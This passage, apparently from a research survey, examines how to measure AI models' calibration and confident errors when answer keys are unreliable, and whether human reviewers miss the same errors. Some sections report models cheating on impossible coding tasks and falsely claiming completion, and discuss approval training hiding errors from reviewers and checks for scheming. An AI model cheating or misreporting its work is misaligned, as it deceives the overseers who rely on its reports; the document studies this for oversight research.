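Lenient grading can have the opposite effect. Suppose a model assigns 0.9 confidence to 90 right answers and five wrong ones, and 0.5 confidence to five more wrong answers. Its AUROC is 0.75. If the graders accept the five wrong answers at 0.9 and reject the five at 0.5, the measured AUROC is 1, and the model's confidence appears to separate right answers from wrong ones perfectly.

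### Disputed answers in Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) shows how large these effects can be. According to The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong*, the research company FutureHouse found that about 29% of the exam's chemistry and biology answers were incorrect or misleading, judging by the published literature. Scale AI later ran its own check and found an error rate of 18%. In physics, *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) reports that 16 of 99 closely reviewed questions had reference answers that were incorrect or physically impossible. Other questions had more than one defensible answer. For example, the reference answer to a question about metal fatigue assumed a standard of ten million load cycles, but one million is an equally common choice.

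Keeping only questions that leading models failed probably made the problem worse, because a model nearly always fails a question whose reference answer is wrong. If 5% of the submitted questions had wrong answers, and models failed 20% of the others, about 21% of the questions that passed this filter would have wrong answers. Human reviewers could have removed some of them, but The Decoder reports that reviewers spent only a few minutes on each question and did not have to fully check its accuracy.

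In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 2,500 HLE questions with the help of experts and models. They accepted 668 without changes, revised 1,143, and left 689 as uncertain, then retested models on the text-only questions. The table compares the original version with the new one, and "revised questions" are those whose wording or answer changed. Calibration error is root-mean-square, as in HLE.

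| Model | Revised questions: accuracy | Revised questions: calibration error | All questions: calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 19% → 49% | 74% → 45% | 56% → 49% |
| GPT-5.2 | 14% → 52% | 63% → 28% | 45% → 36% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 14% → 48% | 70% → 39% | 55% → 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20% → 50% | 59% → 27% | 40% → 32% |
| Grok 4.1 Fast | 8% → 43% | 83% → 47% | 73% → 63% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 8% → 47% | 70% → 28% | 56% → 46% |
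| Qwen3-Max | 14% → 48% | 79% → 44% | 66% → 57% |

On the revised questions, each model's calibration error fell by about as much as its accuracy rose. This suggests that the models' confidence changed little, and that the original exam had marked many confident right answers as wrong. But across all the questions, the revisions reduced calibration error by only 7 to 10 points. All seven models remained badly overconfident, though some of the 689 uncertain questions may still have wrong reference answers.

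The revisions may also favour the models somewhat. Zhai and colleagues used strong models to find questions where the models' answers differed from the reference answer, and to suggest corrections. Experts made the final decisions, but if several models made the same mistake and the experts missed it, that mistake would count as correct under the new answer key.

### Consistency checks

Evaluators can sometimes show that a model is wrong without knowing the right answer, because some sets of answers cannot all be true. In *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023) turn this idea into a general test. They look for related questions whose true answers must satisfy a known rule, then check whether the model's answers break that rule, which would mean at least one of them is wrong.

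Their main example is Leela Chess Zero, a chess engine that plays far better than any human. It rates each position from −1 (a certain loss) to 1 (a certain win). People cannot reliably judge whether these ratings are correct, but some pairs of positions must have the same rating. For example, rotating a board without pawns does not change who should win, and neither does playing the only legal move. The table shows how often Leela's ratings for such pairs differed by more than a given amount.

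| Check | Positions | Above 0.05 | Above 0.25 | Above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotate or reflect a board without pawns | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Play the engine's recommended move | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Play the only legal move | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Swap the two players' positions | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | below 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare but could be serious. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning, then 0% after Black played the move Leela had recommended. When Leela searched eight times as many positions before giving a rating, failures fell by a factor of only 3 to 6.6. A search designed to find contradictions found up to nine times more large ones than random sampling did.

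Fluri and colleagues also tested GPT-4's forecasts of future events. In 10.9% of cases, the probabilities it gave for an event and its opposite added up to less than 0.8 or more than 1.2. On a more complex check based on Bayes' rule, which links the probabilities of two related events, 58.8% of its forecasts violated the rule by more than 0.2.

Some consistency checks can measure overconfidence directly. If a model gives probability p to an event and q to its opposite, exactly one of the two will happen. The average outcome is therefore 0.5, and the model's overconfidence across the pair is

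$$\frac{p+q}{2} - \frac{1}{2} = \frac{p+q-1}{2}$$

If a model's probabilities for two events add up to 1.2, and exactly one of the events must occur, the model is overconfident by an average of 0.1 per event, whichever one occurs. Likewise, its confidence in the options of a multiple-choice question with one right answer should add up to 100%. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues made each of four options appear to be the model's own answer, and the resulting confidence totals imply an average overconfidence of about 25 to 54 points per option. Calculating this does not require an answer key. Wang's impossibility result does not rule out such measurements, because logic limits which answers can be right. However, the measurements do not show how overconfident a model is in the option it would choose.

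Passing the checks is much weaker evidence than failing them. A model that gives every event and its opposite a probability of 0.5 passes the first check even though its answers are uninformative, and a model whose answers are consistent but wrong can pass them all. Reducing one kind of inconsistency also may not reduce others. When Fluri and colleagues told GPT-4 to consider each question together with its opposite, large failures on that check fell from 10.9% to 2.9%, but failures on reworded questions rose from 12.5% to 17.3%, and failures on the Bayes' rule check rose from 58.8% to 68.6%.

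Chen, Da and colleagues (2026) argue in *Position* that the most common confidence methods share the weakness of sampling agreement, which misses mistakes that a model makes every time. Evaluators also cannot assume that different methods will agree with each other. Chen and colleagues compared P(True) with a method that measures how much the meaning of sampled answers varies, taking the 10% of questions that each method rated most uncertain. Of all the questions in the two groups combined, only 8% were in both, compared with about 5% if the groups had been chosen at random.

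### Questions that resolve later

Forecasts are one of the few ways to measure calibration on questions whose answers nobody knows when the model states its confidence. Evaluators wait for the outcome, then check the model's answer against it. If the model's training ended before the event, the model also cannot have memorised the answer.

The main drawback is the delay. Some of Fluri and colleagues' questions concern events as late as 2050, when the model they tested will no longer be in use. Many forecasts can also depend on the same event, such as an election, so a hundred resolved questions may provide much less evidence than a hundred independent ones.

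Evaluators can also misjudge calibration if they count only the questions that have already resolved. Suppose a calibrated model gives each of 100 events a 30% chance of happening by 2030. Six happen in the first year, and the other 94 questions stay open because those events could still happen before the deadline. An audit of only the resolved questions would find that events given a 30% chance happened every time. Evaluators can avoid this by choosing a group of questions with the same deadline and waiting until it passes.

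Good calibration on forecasts may not carry over to other hard tasks, such as writing proofs or safety arguments. There is no particular date when it becomes clear whether a proof is valid or a safety argument is sound, and a model may judge its own work on these tasks quite differently from how it judges the chance of an event.

### Answers hidden from non-expert judges

Evaluators can also study the problem on questions that experts have already answered. They hide the answers from less expert judges, ask the judges to grade the model's answers, then compare the grades with the truth. This shows how often the judges reject right answers (f) and accept wrong ones (g). Rearranging the earlier formula then gives an estimate of the model's true accuracy from the judges' grades:

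$$a = \frac{a' - g}{1 - f - g}$$

The lenient graders described above accept half of all wrong answers, so when the measured accuracy is 95%, the corrected accuracy is (0.95 − 0.5)/0.5 = 90%, which matches the true accuracy.

The correction uses judges' error rates measured on questions that experts can answer, and the judges may do worse on harder ones. Suppose they accept every right answer and 80% of wrong answers on the new task, but the evaluators still assume that they accept only 50% of wrong answers. A model that is right 90% of the time would score 98%, and the evaluators would correct this to 96%, putting the model's error rate at 4% instead of 10%.

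Research mathematics offers some evidence that errors on difficult tasks can be hard to see. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *First Proof Second Batch*, gave four AI systems ten research problems whose solutions mathematicians had found but not published. Thirty experts graded the 39 resulting proofs, with at least two experts per proof. They often noted that the proofs covered routine steps in great detail but skipped the hardest ones, sometimes by citing papers that did not contain the claimed result. A non-expert judge could easily find such a proof convincing.

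The project also shows how much effort reliable labels take at this level. Even if the 39 grades were independent, they could only measure an accuracy near 50% to within about 16 percentage points.

### Labels from several specialists

Some questions are too broad for any one expert to answer, but specialists can still rule out individual answers. A cardiologist may be unable to diagnose a patient and still be sure that the problem isn't the heart. Yin, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision*, show how to estimate a model's accuracy from such judgements, which they call complementary labels:

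1. For each multiple-choice question, choose one of the K options at random.
2. Ask a specialist in that option whether it is correct.
3. If the specialist says no, record whether the model avoided that option.

A right answer always avoids an option that the specialist has correctly ruled out. A wrong answer avoids it with probability (K − 2)/(K − 1), because the option is equally likely to be any of the wrong ones. If q is the share of questions on which the model avoided the option, its accuracy is therefore

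$$A = (K-1)q - (K-2)$$

With four options, a model that avoids the ruled-out option 95% of the time has an estimated accuracy of 3 × 0.95 − 2 = 85%.

These labels contain less information than ordinary ones, so evaluators need 1 + (K − 2)/A times as many for equal precision, where K is the number of options and A is the accuracy. That is 3.5 times as many with four options and 80% accuracy, and 71 times as many with 16 options and 20% accuracy.

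When Yin and colleagues used enough complementary labels to match the expected precision of a small ordinary sample, their estimates were within about 2 to 4 points of the accuracy measured with all the ordinary labels. But they simulated the specialists' judgements from known answers, so the experiment did not test how reliable real specialists would be. Specialists' mistakes could greatly distort the accuracy estimate, because the formula multiplies any error in q by K − 1. With four options, a 2-point error in q becomes a 6-point error in estimated accuracy.

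Yin and colleagues estimate accuracy, but evaluators could measure calibration by applying the same formula to each group of answers with similar confidence. The method could also help measure confident errors. When a model picks an option that a specialist has ruled out, its answer is wrong if the specialist is reliable. Because evaluators choose at random which option the specialist judges, the errors they catch are a random sample of all the model's errors. The share of caught errors with confidence above the review threshold therefore estimates the share of all errors that would escape review. The method works only for questions with a fixed list of options, and only if specialists can judge each option separately.

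### Formal proofs and research problems

In mathematics, a proof checker such as Lean can supply correctness labels for proofs too long or unfamiliar for any available expert to check. The model writes its proof in a formal language, and the program confirms that each step follows from the rules. Unlike a human judge, it does not accept a step because it sounds plausible. People still have to make sure that the formal statement means the same as the original question.

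Proof checking identifies correct answers much more readily than wrong ones, because an answer may still be right when the model fails to produce a valid formal proof. If evaluators counted only the answers with valid proofs, all of them would be correct, whatever confidence the model had stated. A better test is to have the model estimate in advance its chance of producing a valid proof within a set time, because every attempt then has a clear outcome. However, this measures the model's confidence that it can prove a result, and a reviewer may care more about whether the result is true.

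AI systems solved several well-known open problems in 2026, so records of their confidence beforehand would be valuable. The closest evidence so far includes Khaitan and colleagues' study of unsolved conjectures, but the model in that study had chosen the problems because it predicted it would do well on them.

The First Proof project tests models on problems that other people chose. For the first set, Abouzaid, Blumberg and colleagues published ten research questions in *First Proof* (2026) and kept the answers encrypted for a short time. The scoring of the third set, whose solutions came out in October 2026, also gave systems a reason to judge whether each proof was good enough to submit. According to *From Solvers to Research* (2026), an incorrect solution could receive a negative score, while a blank or openly partial one received zero for correctness.

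*Continual Graph Memory and Community Infrastructure for AI-Assisted Mathematical Discovery* (2026) reports that ProofCouncil solved nine of the ten problems, GPT-6 Astra seven, MerLean four, Siege three, and Humanize none. Siege, which uses Claude Opus 5.5, declined to submit solutions to five problems, so three of its five submissions were correct. ProofCouncil must have solved at least four of the five problems that Siege declined, so AI systems at the time could solve most of them.

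Siege's choices may have been sensible if its unsubmitted attempts were poor, but the scores alone cannot show this. A decision to submit or decline also gives much less information than a stated probability. Future rounds could record confidence on research problems directly by asking each system, before the experts grade its proof, how likely the proof is to be correct. At ten problems a round, though, it would take many rounds to measure calibration precisely.

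## Whether models' confident errors are the ones human reviewers miss

Confidence-triggered review can fail in two ways. The model may be so confident in a wrong answer that no reviewer sees it, or a reviewer may see the answer and miss the mistake. How well the process works depends partly on whether reviewers would also miss the errors the model is confident in. Good evidence shows that people often accept a model's wrong answers, and that more capable models share more of their mistakes with each other. But there is very little evidence on whether reviewers are especially likely to miss these high-confidence errors.

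### How overlap changes what reviewers find

Suppose a model makes 100 errors, 60 with confidence low enough to be flagged for review and 40 that are confident errors. Reviewers who checked every answer would catch 80 of the 100 errors and miss 20.

Given these totals, anywhere from zero to 20 errors could escape both the model and the reviewers. The number is 20 if every error that reviewers would miss is a confident error. It is 8 if the two kinds of failure are independent, since reviewers would then miss 20% of the 40 confident errors. It is zero if reviewers would recognise every confident error.

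| | Full overlap | Independence | No overlap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Errors that neither the model flags nor reviewers would catch | 20 | 8 | 0 |
| Flagged errors that reviewers catch | 60 | 48 | 40 |
| Errors that get through confidence-triggered review | 40 | 52 | 60 |
| Errors the same reviewers would find among the 40 unflagged | 20 | 32 | 40 |

Confidence-triggered review lets through the fewest errors when overlap is full, meaning that the model is confident in every error reviewers would miss, because reviewers then catch every error they are sent. With no overlap, reviewers are sent all 20 of the errors they cannot recognise, while 40 errors they would have caught are never reviewed.

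However, full overlap also hides errors from an audit. If the same reviewers check the unflagged answers, they find only 20 of the 40 errors there, so the model's confident errors appear half as common as they are. Dividing by the reviewers' overall catch rate of 80% does not correct this, because it gives estimates of 25, 40 and 50 errors in the three cases, while the true number is 40 in each.

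The degree of overlap also affects what a developer should do about the remaining errors. Reviewing every answer would leave 20 errors in all three cases. With no overlap, that would be a drop from 60, so more review by the same people would help a lot. With full overlap, it would be a drop from only 40, and reducing errors further would require different reviewers or a different kind of check.

### Why separate checks fail together

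Software engineers studied a similar problem decades ago. In N-version programming, separate teams write programs from the same specification, and the system compares the programs' outputs to catch faults. The method should be very reliable if the programs fail independently.

In 1986, John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested whether 27 independently written programs would fail independently of one another. According to Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, the programs failed on the same inputs far more often than they would have if their failures were independent. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) attributes this to programmers reading ambiguous specifications the same way, choosing similar designs and reasoning similarly.

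Dave Eckhardt and Larry Lee had already offered a more general explanation, which is that some inputs are hard for everyone. Their model also applies to review. For an error x, let m(x) be the chance that the model fails to flag it and r(x) the chance that reviewers would miss it. If the two failures are independent for any particular error, the share of errors that escape both is

$$P(\text{both}) = E[m]\,E[r] + \text{Cov}(m, r)$$

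The first term is the value we would expect if, across all errors, whether the model flags an error were independent of whether reviewers miss it. The covariance is positive when reviewers tend to miss the errors that the model tends not to flag.

For example, suppose 50 of the 100 errors are subtle and 50 are obvious. The model fails to flag 70% of the subtle errors and 10% of the obvious ones, and reviewers miss 35% and 5%, respectively. The overall rates are still 40% and 20%, but 12.5 errors now escape both on average, compared with 8 under independence. The reviewers never saw the model's confidence, and the extra overlap comes entirely from some errors being harder to notice.

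Ghanem proposes measuring this overlap with a coincident-failure ratio, which is the observed rate of joint failure divided by the rate expected if failures were independent. For confidence-triggered review, it equals the reviewers' miss rate on confident errors divided by their miss rate on all errors. The ratio is 2.5 with full overlap, 1 with independence, 0 with no overlap, and about 1.6 in the example with subtle errors.

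The covariance can also be negative. Bev Littlewood and Douglas Miller showed that programs can fail together less often than independent programs would if their makers deliberately use different methods, so that each program is strong where another is weak. A proof checker could complement a human reviewer in this way. A second check can be useful even without independence. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) cites later work that found multi-version systems may still be more reliable in practice.

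Ghanem argues that the errors of AI systems built from similar data will overlap more than those of human programmers, because a model that tends to write a certain flaw will also tend not to recognise it. He cites two 2026 repetitions of the Knight and Leveson experiment with coding agents, both of which found that the agents' programs often failed together. He also points out that a person who reads a model's verdict before forming their own view is no longer an independent check.

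### Similar mistakes in more capable models

Developers increasingly use one model to review another, so it matters whether models share blind spots. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured how similar models' mistakes are. Simple agreement is misleading here, because two very accurate models agree on most questions just by being right. Their measure, chance-adjusted probabilistic agreement (CAPA), removes the agreement that accuracy alone would produce:

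$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}}$$

The observed agreement c_obs is the chance that two models choose the same option, averaged over questions, if each picks at random according to its own probabilities. The expected agreement c_exp is what two independent models would reach. If the models give the right option average probabilities of a₁ and a₂, and each question has M options, then

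$$c_{\text{exp}} = a_1 a_2 + \frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{M-1}$$

The second term is the chance that two independent models pick the same wrong option. For two models with an average probability of 0.8 on four-option questions, c_exp is about 0.65. If they actually agree 80% of the time, κ is about 0.42. A κ of 0 means the models agree no more than independent models would, and a κ of 1 means they always agree.

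Goel and colleagues applied this to 130 models on two benchmarks of hard multiple-choice questions, MMLU-Pro and BIG-Bench Hard. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with others in its group from different developers. More accurate models made more similar mistakes. This held in all 14 subjects of MMLU-Pro and was stronger among models trained to follow instructions. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so the study does not show whether the trend has continued.

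Question difficulty, by contrast, had little effect on how similar the models' mistakes were. The researchers rated each question's difficulty by how many models failed it, and similarity was almost constant across difficulty levels, rising slightly on the hardest questions. They conclude that difficulty does not explain the trend. The result also suggests that moving to harder questions may make models' mistakes only slightly more alike, at least within the range of difficulty these benchmarks cover.

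When nine judge models graded written answers from 39 models without an answer key, they were also biased towards models that made mistakes similar to their own. After the researchers accounted for the accuracy of the model being graded, the correlation between similarity and score was between 0.35 and 0.65, depending on the judge. For example, Qwen2.5-72B judged a smaller Qwen model to be right on 71% of questions and Llama 3.1 70B on 67%, although Llama was more accurate on multiple-choice versions of the questions (51% against 41%).

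These results give good reason to doubt that a second model will catch a first model's confident errors, especially if both are highly capable. A trigger that flags answers on which two models disagree has the same problem, because it misses every mistake they share. The study did not compare models' mistakes with people's.

### How people judge answers they have already seen

*Confirmation bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2025) reports two experiments on people who knew that a model was usually but not always right. In the first, 192 people recruited online each answered four two-option questions, one each on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of Lojban, a constructed language. For each question, participants gave a probability for their answer, discussed the question with GPT-3.5, then gave a new probability. The researchers selected questions so that the model's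 direct answer was right on exactly three of each person's four.

Participants were right 55% of the time before the conversation and 71% afterwards, still below the model's 75%. They moved towards the model's answer even when it was wrong, though less than when it was right. The average shift would take someone who gave the model's answer a 50% chance to about 82% when the model was right and 69% when it was wrong.

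Each participant faced one question on which the model's direct answer was wrong, and 72 of the 192 participants still answered it correctly. In 20 of these 72 cases, the model had supported the right answer during the conversation. In 40 others, the participant had got the model to contradict itself, pieced together the right answer from its replies, or both. Recchia and colleagues warn that looking for contradictions would probably not work against a model whose false beliefs are consistent.

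Half the participants also read arguments that the model had written for both options. This did not significantly improve their overall accuracy, but in an exploratory analysis they were more accurate than the other group when the model's direct answer was wrong. Making people consider the alternative may therefore reduce the overlap between a model's errors and theirs.

In the second experiment, people had more time and better resources. The team paid 106 freelancers to answer 48 questions from similar fields. Participants read GPT-4's answer and reasoning, then researched the question online for about 20 minutes. GPT-4's answers were right 75% of the time. Half of the participants also received research suggestions that GPT-4 had written to help them check its answer. Those with suggestions were right 73% of the time and those without 74%, which was not a statistically significant difference.

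The online research made participants more confident in the model's answer, even when it was wrong. This also happened in a later group who earned a $15 bonus for each correct answer. The researchers suggest that people became more confident whenever they found support for any of the model's claims, without finding the one that was wrong.

Another ten people researched the questions with no AI help and were also right 73% of the time. If their errors had been independent of the model's, both would have been wrong on only about 7% of questions, so an ideal combination could have reached about 93%. Participants who saw the model's answer scored far below this. Either the same questions were hard for both people and the model, or seeing the answer stopped people from using what they would otherwise have found. The published results do not separate these explanations, and the unassisted group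 was very small. Two of its members scored 88% and 90%, higher than any of the 106 people in the main experiment.

Recchia and colleagues also re-examined data from a 2022 study by Samuel Bowman and others, in which people working with a model had outperformed both the model and people working alone. On factual questions, participants who answered correctly had exchanged fewer messages with the model than those who answered incorrectly (an average of 4.5 against 5.6). A repeat of the experiment found a larger difference (3.6 against 5.8). This suggests that people may have succeeded by answering when they already knew the answer and deferring to the model when they didn't. This strategy works only while people know things the model doesn't, and that advantage shrinks as models improve.

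The evidence for this account is indirect. People may simply have talked longer about harder questions, and no such relationship appeared on a reading comprehension test.

### Wrong advice and the willingness to say "I don't know"

A reviewer who does not know whether an answer is right should say so, since this tells the developer that the answer needs a better expert. Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026), in *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, tested whether AI advice discourages people from admitting they don't know. Across five experiments, 3,132 participants answered six questions about minor visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, and could always decline to answer. The researchers chose the questions and the model so that the advice was almost always wrong.

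The table shows the share of "I don't know" answers. In the versions with stakes, participants earned ten cents for a right answer and lost ten cents for a wrong one.

| Experiment | Participants | Without AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1a: live model, on request | 314 | 36% | 6% |
| 1b: prepared wrong answers, on request | 310 | 44% | 3% |
| 2: no stakes | 812 in both versions | 17% | 1% |
| 2: stakes | | 21% | 2% |
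| 3: no stakes | 843 in both versions | 32% | 2% |
| 3: stakes, with reminders | | 41% | 8% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, no stakes | 853 in both versions | 35% | 1% |
| 4: advice shown automatically, stakes | | 39% | 7% |

AI advice also made people less accurate and more confident. In the second experiment, without stakes, the share of correct answers fell from 28% to 10%, while average confidence rose from 29.6 to 75.9. With stakes, participants asked for advice slightly less often and got more answers right, but were still much less accurate than people without AI.

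These participants were answering questions and could not check the advice. Reviewers with relevant expertise who were told explicitly to look for mistakes would probably do better. The results are most relevant to tasks that reviewers barely know enough to judge, where they might otherwise have said they were unsure. If the model's answer removes that doubt, the developer gets a wrong judgement and no warning that the reviewer found the task difficult.

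### Confident wording

A model's wording also affects whether people check its answer. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) showed bilingual participants difficult geography questions with only the start of a model's answer, such as "I think it's". Participants chose whether to rely on the answer or look it up. When the wording was strongly confident, they relied on the answer 65% of the time on average, from 55% in French to 79% in Japanese.

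Rathi and colleagues multiplied these shares by the models' error rate for strongly worded answers to a separate set of exam questions. The result estimates the share of strongly worded answers that are wrong and that someone would rely on. For GPT-4o it was 7.5% in English, 8.7% in French, 9.6% in German and 11.7% in Japanese. Japanese speakers faced the highest risk even though the model expressed uncertainty more often in Japanese, partly because these speakers were also more willing to rely on answers that expressed uncertainty.

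Multiplying the two rates assumes that people are equally likely to rely on right and wrong answers with the same wording. That assumption was reasonable in the experiment, where participants never saw the answers. A reviewer who reads the full answer might spot some of the errors, which would lower the risk, or find the wrong answers especially persuasive, which would raise it.

These findings suggest that showing reviewers a model's confidence could make them miss more of its confident errors, because they would check confident answers less carefully. Sun and colleagues' participants likewise became more overconfident when they saw a model's confidence as well as its answer. An audit of unflagged answers is especially prone to this effect, because reviewers who know how the trigger works know that the model was confident in all of them. Mixing flagged and unflagged answers and hiding the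 confidence scores would help. Having reviewers record their own view before they see the model's answer would help more, though it takes longer.

### The case that people and models fail differently

Models and people learn in very different ways, so they may find different things difficult. Kordi and colleagues found that how difficult a question was for models correlated only weakly with human indicators of difficulty, such as school grade. If people readily notice the errors that models make with confidence, reviewers might miss few of them even without a review process designed to catch them.

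Sung, Fleisig and colleagues (2025) made the most direct comparison in *GRACE*, testing people and models on the same 243 trivia questions. Each question is a series of clues that become easier, and a player buzzes in when confident enough to answer. The researchers held 93 matches between experienced human teams and three models, or between two human teams. They also asked 15 players to give an answer after every clue and say whether they would have buzzed.

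Most of the time, people were more than 50% likely to buzz when they had the right answer, while the models stayed below 45%. The models were generally more likely than people to buzz with a wrong answer. Some of the models' errors were unlike any that people made. When the answer was Ludwig Wittgenstein's *Philosophical Investigations*, models guessed "Fermat's Little Theorem" and "The Lion, the Witch and the Wardrobe". A reviewer who saw that the clues described a work of philosophy would easily reject both.

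Other errors were more plausible. One question described how Alice Walker travelled to Eatonville to write about the author Zora Neale Hurston, and GPT-4 answered "Zora Neale Hurston". The human players answered correctly, but someone skimming the question might have missed GPT-4's mistake.

Sung and colleagues also propose a measure that gives more weight to a model's confident errors when people do not yet know the answer. For each question it is

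$$\text{CalScore} = 1 - r\bigl(E_t[(1 - h_t)\,g_t\,c_t]\bigr)$$

Here c_t is the model's confidence after clue t, and g_t is 1 if its answer is right and −1 if it is wrong. The term h_t is the share of human buzzes up to clue t that were correct, and r rescales the result to run from 0 to 1, where higher is worse. All six models tested did worse with the human weighting than without it. With verbalised confidence, the weighting raised the score very slightly for GPT-4 (from 0.584 to 0.588) and more for Mistral 7B (from 0.790 to 0.881).

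This measure comes close to testing overlap on single questions, but early clues are hard for both people and models, so a higher score may reflect only shared difficulty. The questions are also biased towards showing that people and models fail differently, because the writers revised their clues until GPT-3.5 answered wrongly but people could still answer correctly.

### The case that reviewers will miss models' errors

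Bowkis and colleagues accept that AI agents will make mistakes unlike those of people, but expect this to make review harder because reviewers look for the kinds of error they know. In one of their examples, an agent names a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals to the model under test that researchers are checking it for scheming, or pursuing a hidden objective. The file name is trivial to fix, but a reviewer might not think to check it because a human researcher would be unlikely to make such a mistake.

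An error that people are unlikely to make can therefore be either easy or hard for them to notice. The bizarre trivia answers and the file name are both unlike human mistakes, but anyone who reads the clues can see that the trivia answers are wrong, while the file name is easy to overlook. GRACE provides much more evidence about which errors people make than about which ones they would catch.

Bowkis and colleagues' stronger argument is that training a model on human approval removes the errors people notice and leaves the ones they miss. Suppose a model starts with 100 errors, of which reviewers would catch 80. If training removes 60 of those 80 and none of the rest, 40 errors remain, and reviewers would miss 20 of them. The model makes fewer errors, but the share that reviewers miss has risen from 20% to 50%.

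The same pressure could affect confidence. If developers train a model to predict whether reviewers will approve its answer, it will learn to state high confidence in wrong answers that reviewers accept and low confidence in those they would reject. In the extreme case, the model's confident errors would be exactly the errors that reviewers miss. Developers could avoid this by training on answers marked by a program or a better expert, where such answers exist.

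This argument is plausible but mostly theoretical. Bowkis and colleagues cite developers' reports that current models sometimes misrepresent their work. For example, Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat on 45% of impossible coding tasks, and GPT-5.5 falsely reported completing an impossible coding task in 29% of samples. But Bowkis and colleagues also say that many errors in current models' research are still relatively easy to catch, so the evidence that a growing share of errors is undetectable is weak.

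### Correlated errors in AI research

Overlap between models' confident errors and the errors reviewers miss matters especially when people combine many pieces of AI-generated work. Bowkis and colleagues consider a plan in which AI agents do the research that shows whether the next, more capable agent is safe to deploy. Even if the uncertainty reported in each study is accurate, combining the studies can produce far too much confidence.

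Suppose ten papers each conclude that the next agent is not scheming, and each has a 20% chance of being misleading. If the papers were independent, the chance that all ten were misleading would be 0.2¹⁰, or about one in ten million. But if all ten depend on the same assumption, which has a 5% chance of being false, and are all misleading whenever it is false, that chance is at least 5%. The confidence in each paper could be perfectly calibrated in both cases.

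Human research has this problem too, since researchers share methods and biases. Bowkis and colleagues expect it to be worse with AI agents, because the agents may share weights, training data and a training process, and can produce more papers than reviewers can compare. Some dependencies may appear only across a group of papers and not between any two of them.

Reviewing the least confident claims in each paper would do little to solve this problem, because a model may be highly confident in an assumption that all its papers rely on. Reviewers would have to examine what the papers have in common. Bowkis and colleagues suggest adapting methods from forecasting and safety engineering, such as diagrams of how pieces of evidence depend on each other.

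### What a direct test would require

None of these experiments measured how reviewers' ability to catch a model's errors changes with the model's confidence. Recchia and colleagues measured how often people accepted wrong answers, but not how confident the model was in each one. Sung and colleagues recorded both people's and models' confidence, but the people were answering questions themselves rather than reviewing a model's answers. Any estimate of how much a model's confident errors overlap with the errors reviewers miss is therefore mostly a guess, particularly for tasks harder than the model's training data.

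To test this directly, researchers would collect a model's wrong answers along with its confidence in each, mix them with right answers, and have reviewers check them all without seeing the confidence. They would then compare the share of confident errors that reviewers miss with the share of flagged errors they miss. In the earlier example with subtle and obvious errors, those shares would be about 31% and 12.5%, a gap of about 19 percentage points. The margin of error on the gap would be about 17 points with 100 wrong answers and about 8 with 400. Repeating the test with the model's confidence visible would show how much of the overlap between confident errors and missed errors comes from reviewers seeing that confidence.

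The researchers would also have to repeat it at several difficulty levels, because overlap on easy tasks may not predict overlap on hard ones. At every level, the answer key has to come from people or tools more reliable than the reviewers. If the reviewers wrote it, every error they missed would count as a correct answer, and the overlap would appear to be zero.

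## Using a strong model's confidence to find a weak supervisor's wrong labels

Developers usually use a model's confidence to judge its answers, but they can also use it to check the model's training labels. If a weak supervisor (a person or model less capable than the one learning from it) labels an answer as wrong while the strong model is confident that it is right, the label may be mistaken. This check needs no answer key, which makes it attractive for tasks whose answers nobody knows. But it works only where the strong model is more reliable than its supervisor, and hard tasks can make both less reliable.

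### When a disagreement means the label is wrong

Take a question with a yes-or-no answer. The model is right with probability p, the supervisor is right with probability q, and their errors are independent. When they disagree, exactly one of them is right, so the chance that the label is wrong is

$$P(\text{label wrong} \mid \text{disagreement}) = \frac{p(1-q)}{p(1-q) + (1-p)q}$$

With two possible labels and independent errors, if the supervisor is right 80% of the time and the model 90%, the supervisor's label is wrong in 0.18/0.26, or 69%, of their disagreements. If the model states a confidence of 0.9 but is right only 60% of the time, the share is 0.12/0.44, or 27%. A developer who trusted the stated confidence would reverse the label after every disagreement. If 800 of 1,000 labels were right to begin with, this would leave 900 right in the first case and 600 in the second.

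The chance exceeds one half only when p is greater than q. Calibration therefore matters more for overwriting labels than for choosing which ones an expert reviews, because overwriting requires estimating whether the model is more likely to be right than the supervisor.

For yes-or-no questions, reversing every disputed label is the same as using the model's answers throughout. Confidence helps only if it shows where the model is reliable. For example, a model might be right 95% of the time on half the questions and 60% on the rest, while the supervisor is right 80% of the time on both halves. The model's overall accuracy is then 77.5%, slightly below the supervisor's. Using the model's answers on the first half and the supervisor's on the second makes 87.5% of the labels correct.

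The errors are also unlikely to be independent, since models and their supervisors can fail on the same questions. Suppose the 90% model makes all 100 of its errors on questions that the supervisor also got wrong. Every disagreement then identifies a wrong label, but there are only 100 disagreements. The other 100 wrong labels go undetected because the model agrees with them.

### Letting a strong model keep its disagreements

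Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, used small language models to stand in for people supervising a system more capable than themselves. Their experiments, which used OpenAI's GPT-4 family, worked as follows:

1. Train a small model on correct labels, then have it label new examples.
2. Train a large model on the small model's labels.
3. Train another copy of the large model on correct labels, to find the best performance it could reach.

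They measured success by the performance gap recovered (PGR):

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{supervisor}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{supervisor}}$$

For example, if the supervisor scores 60%, the student 75% and the copy trained on correct labels 90%, the PGR is 0.5. A student that only matches its supervisor has a PGR of zero.

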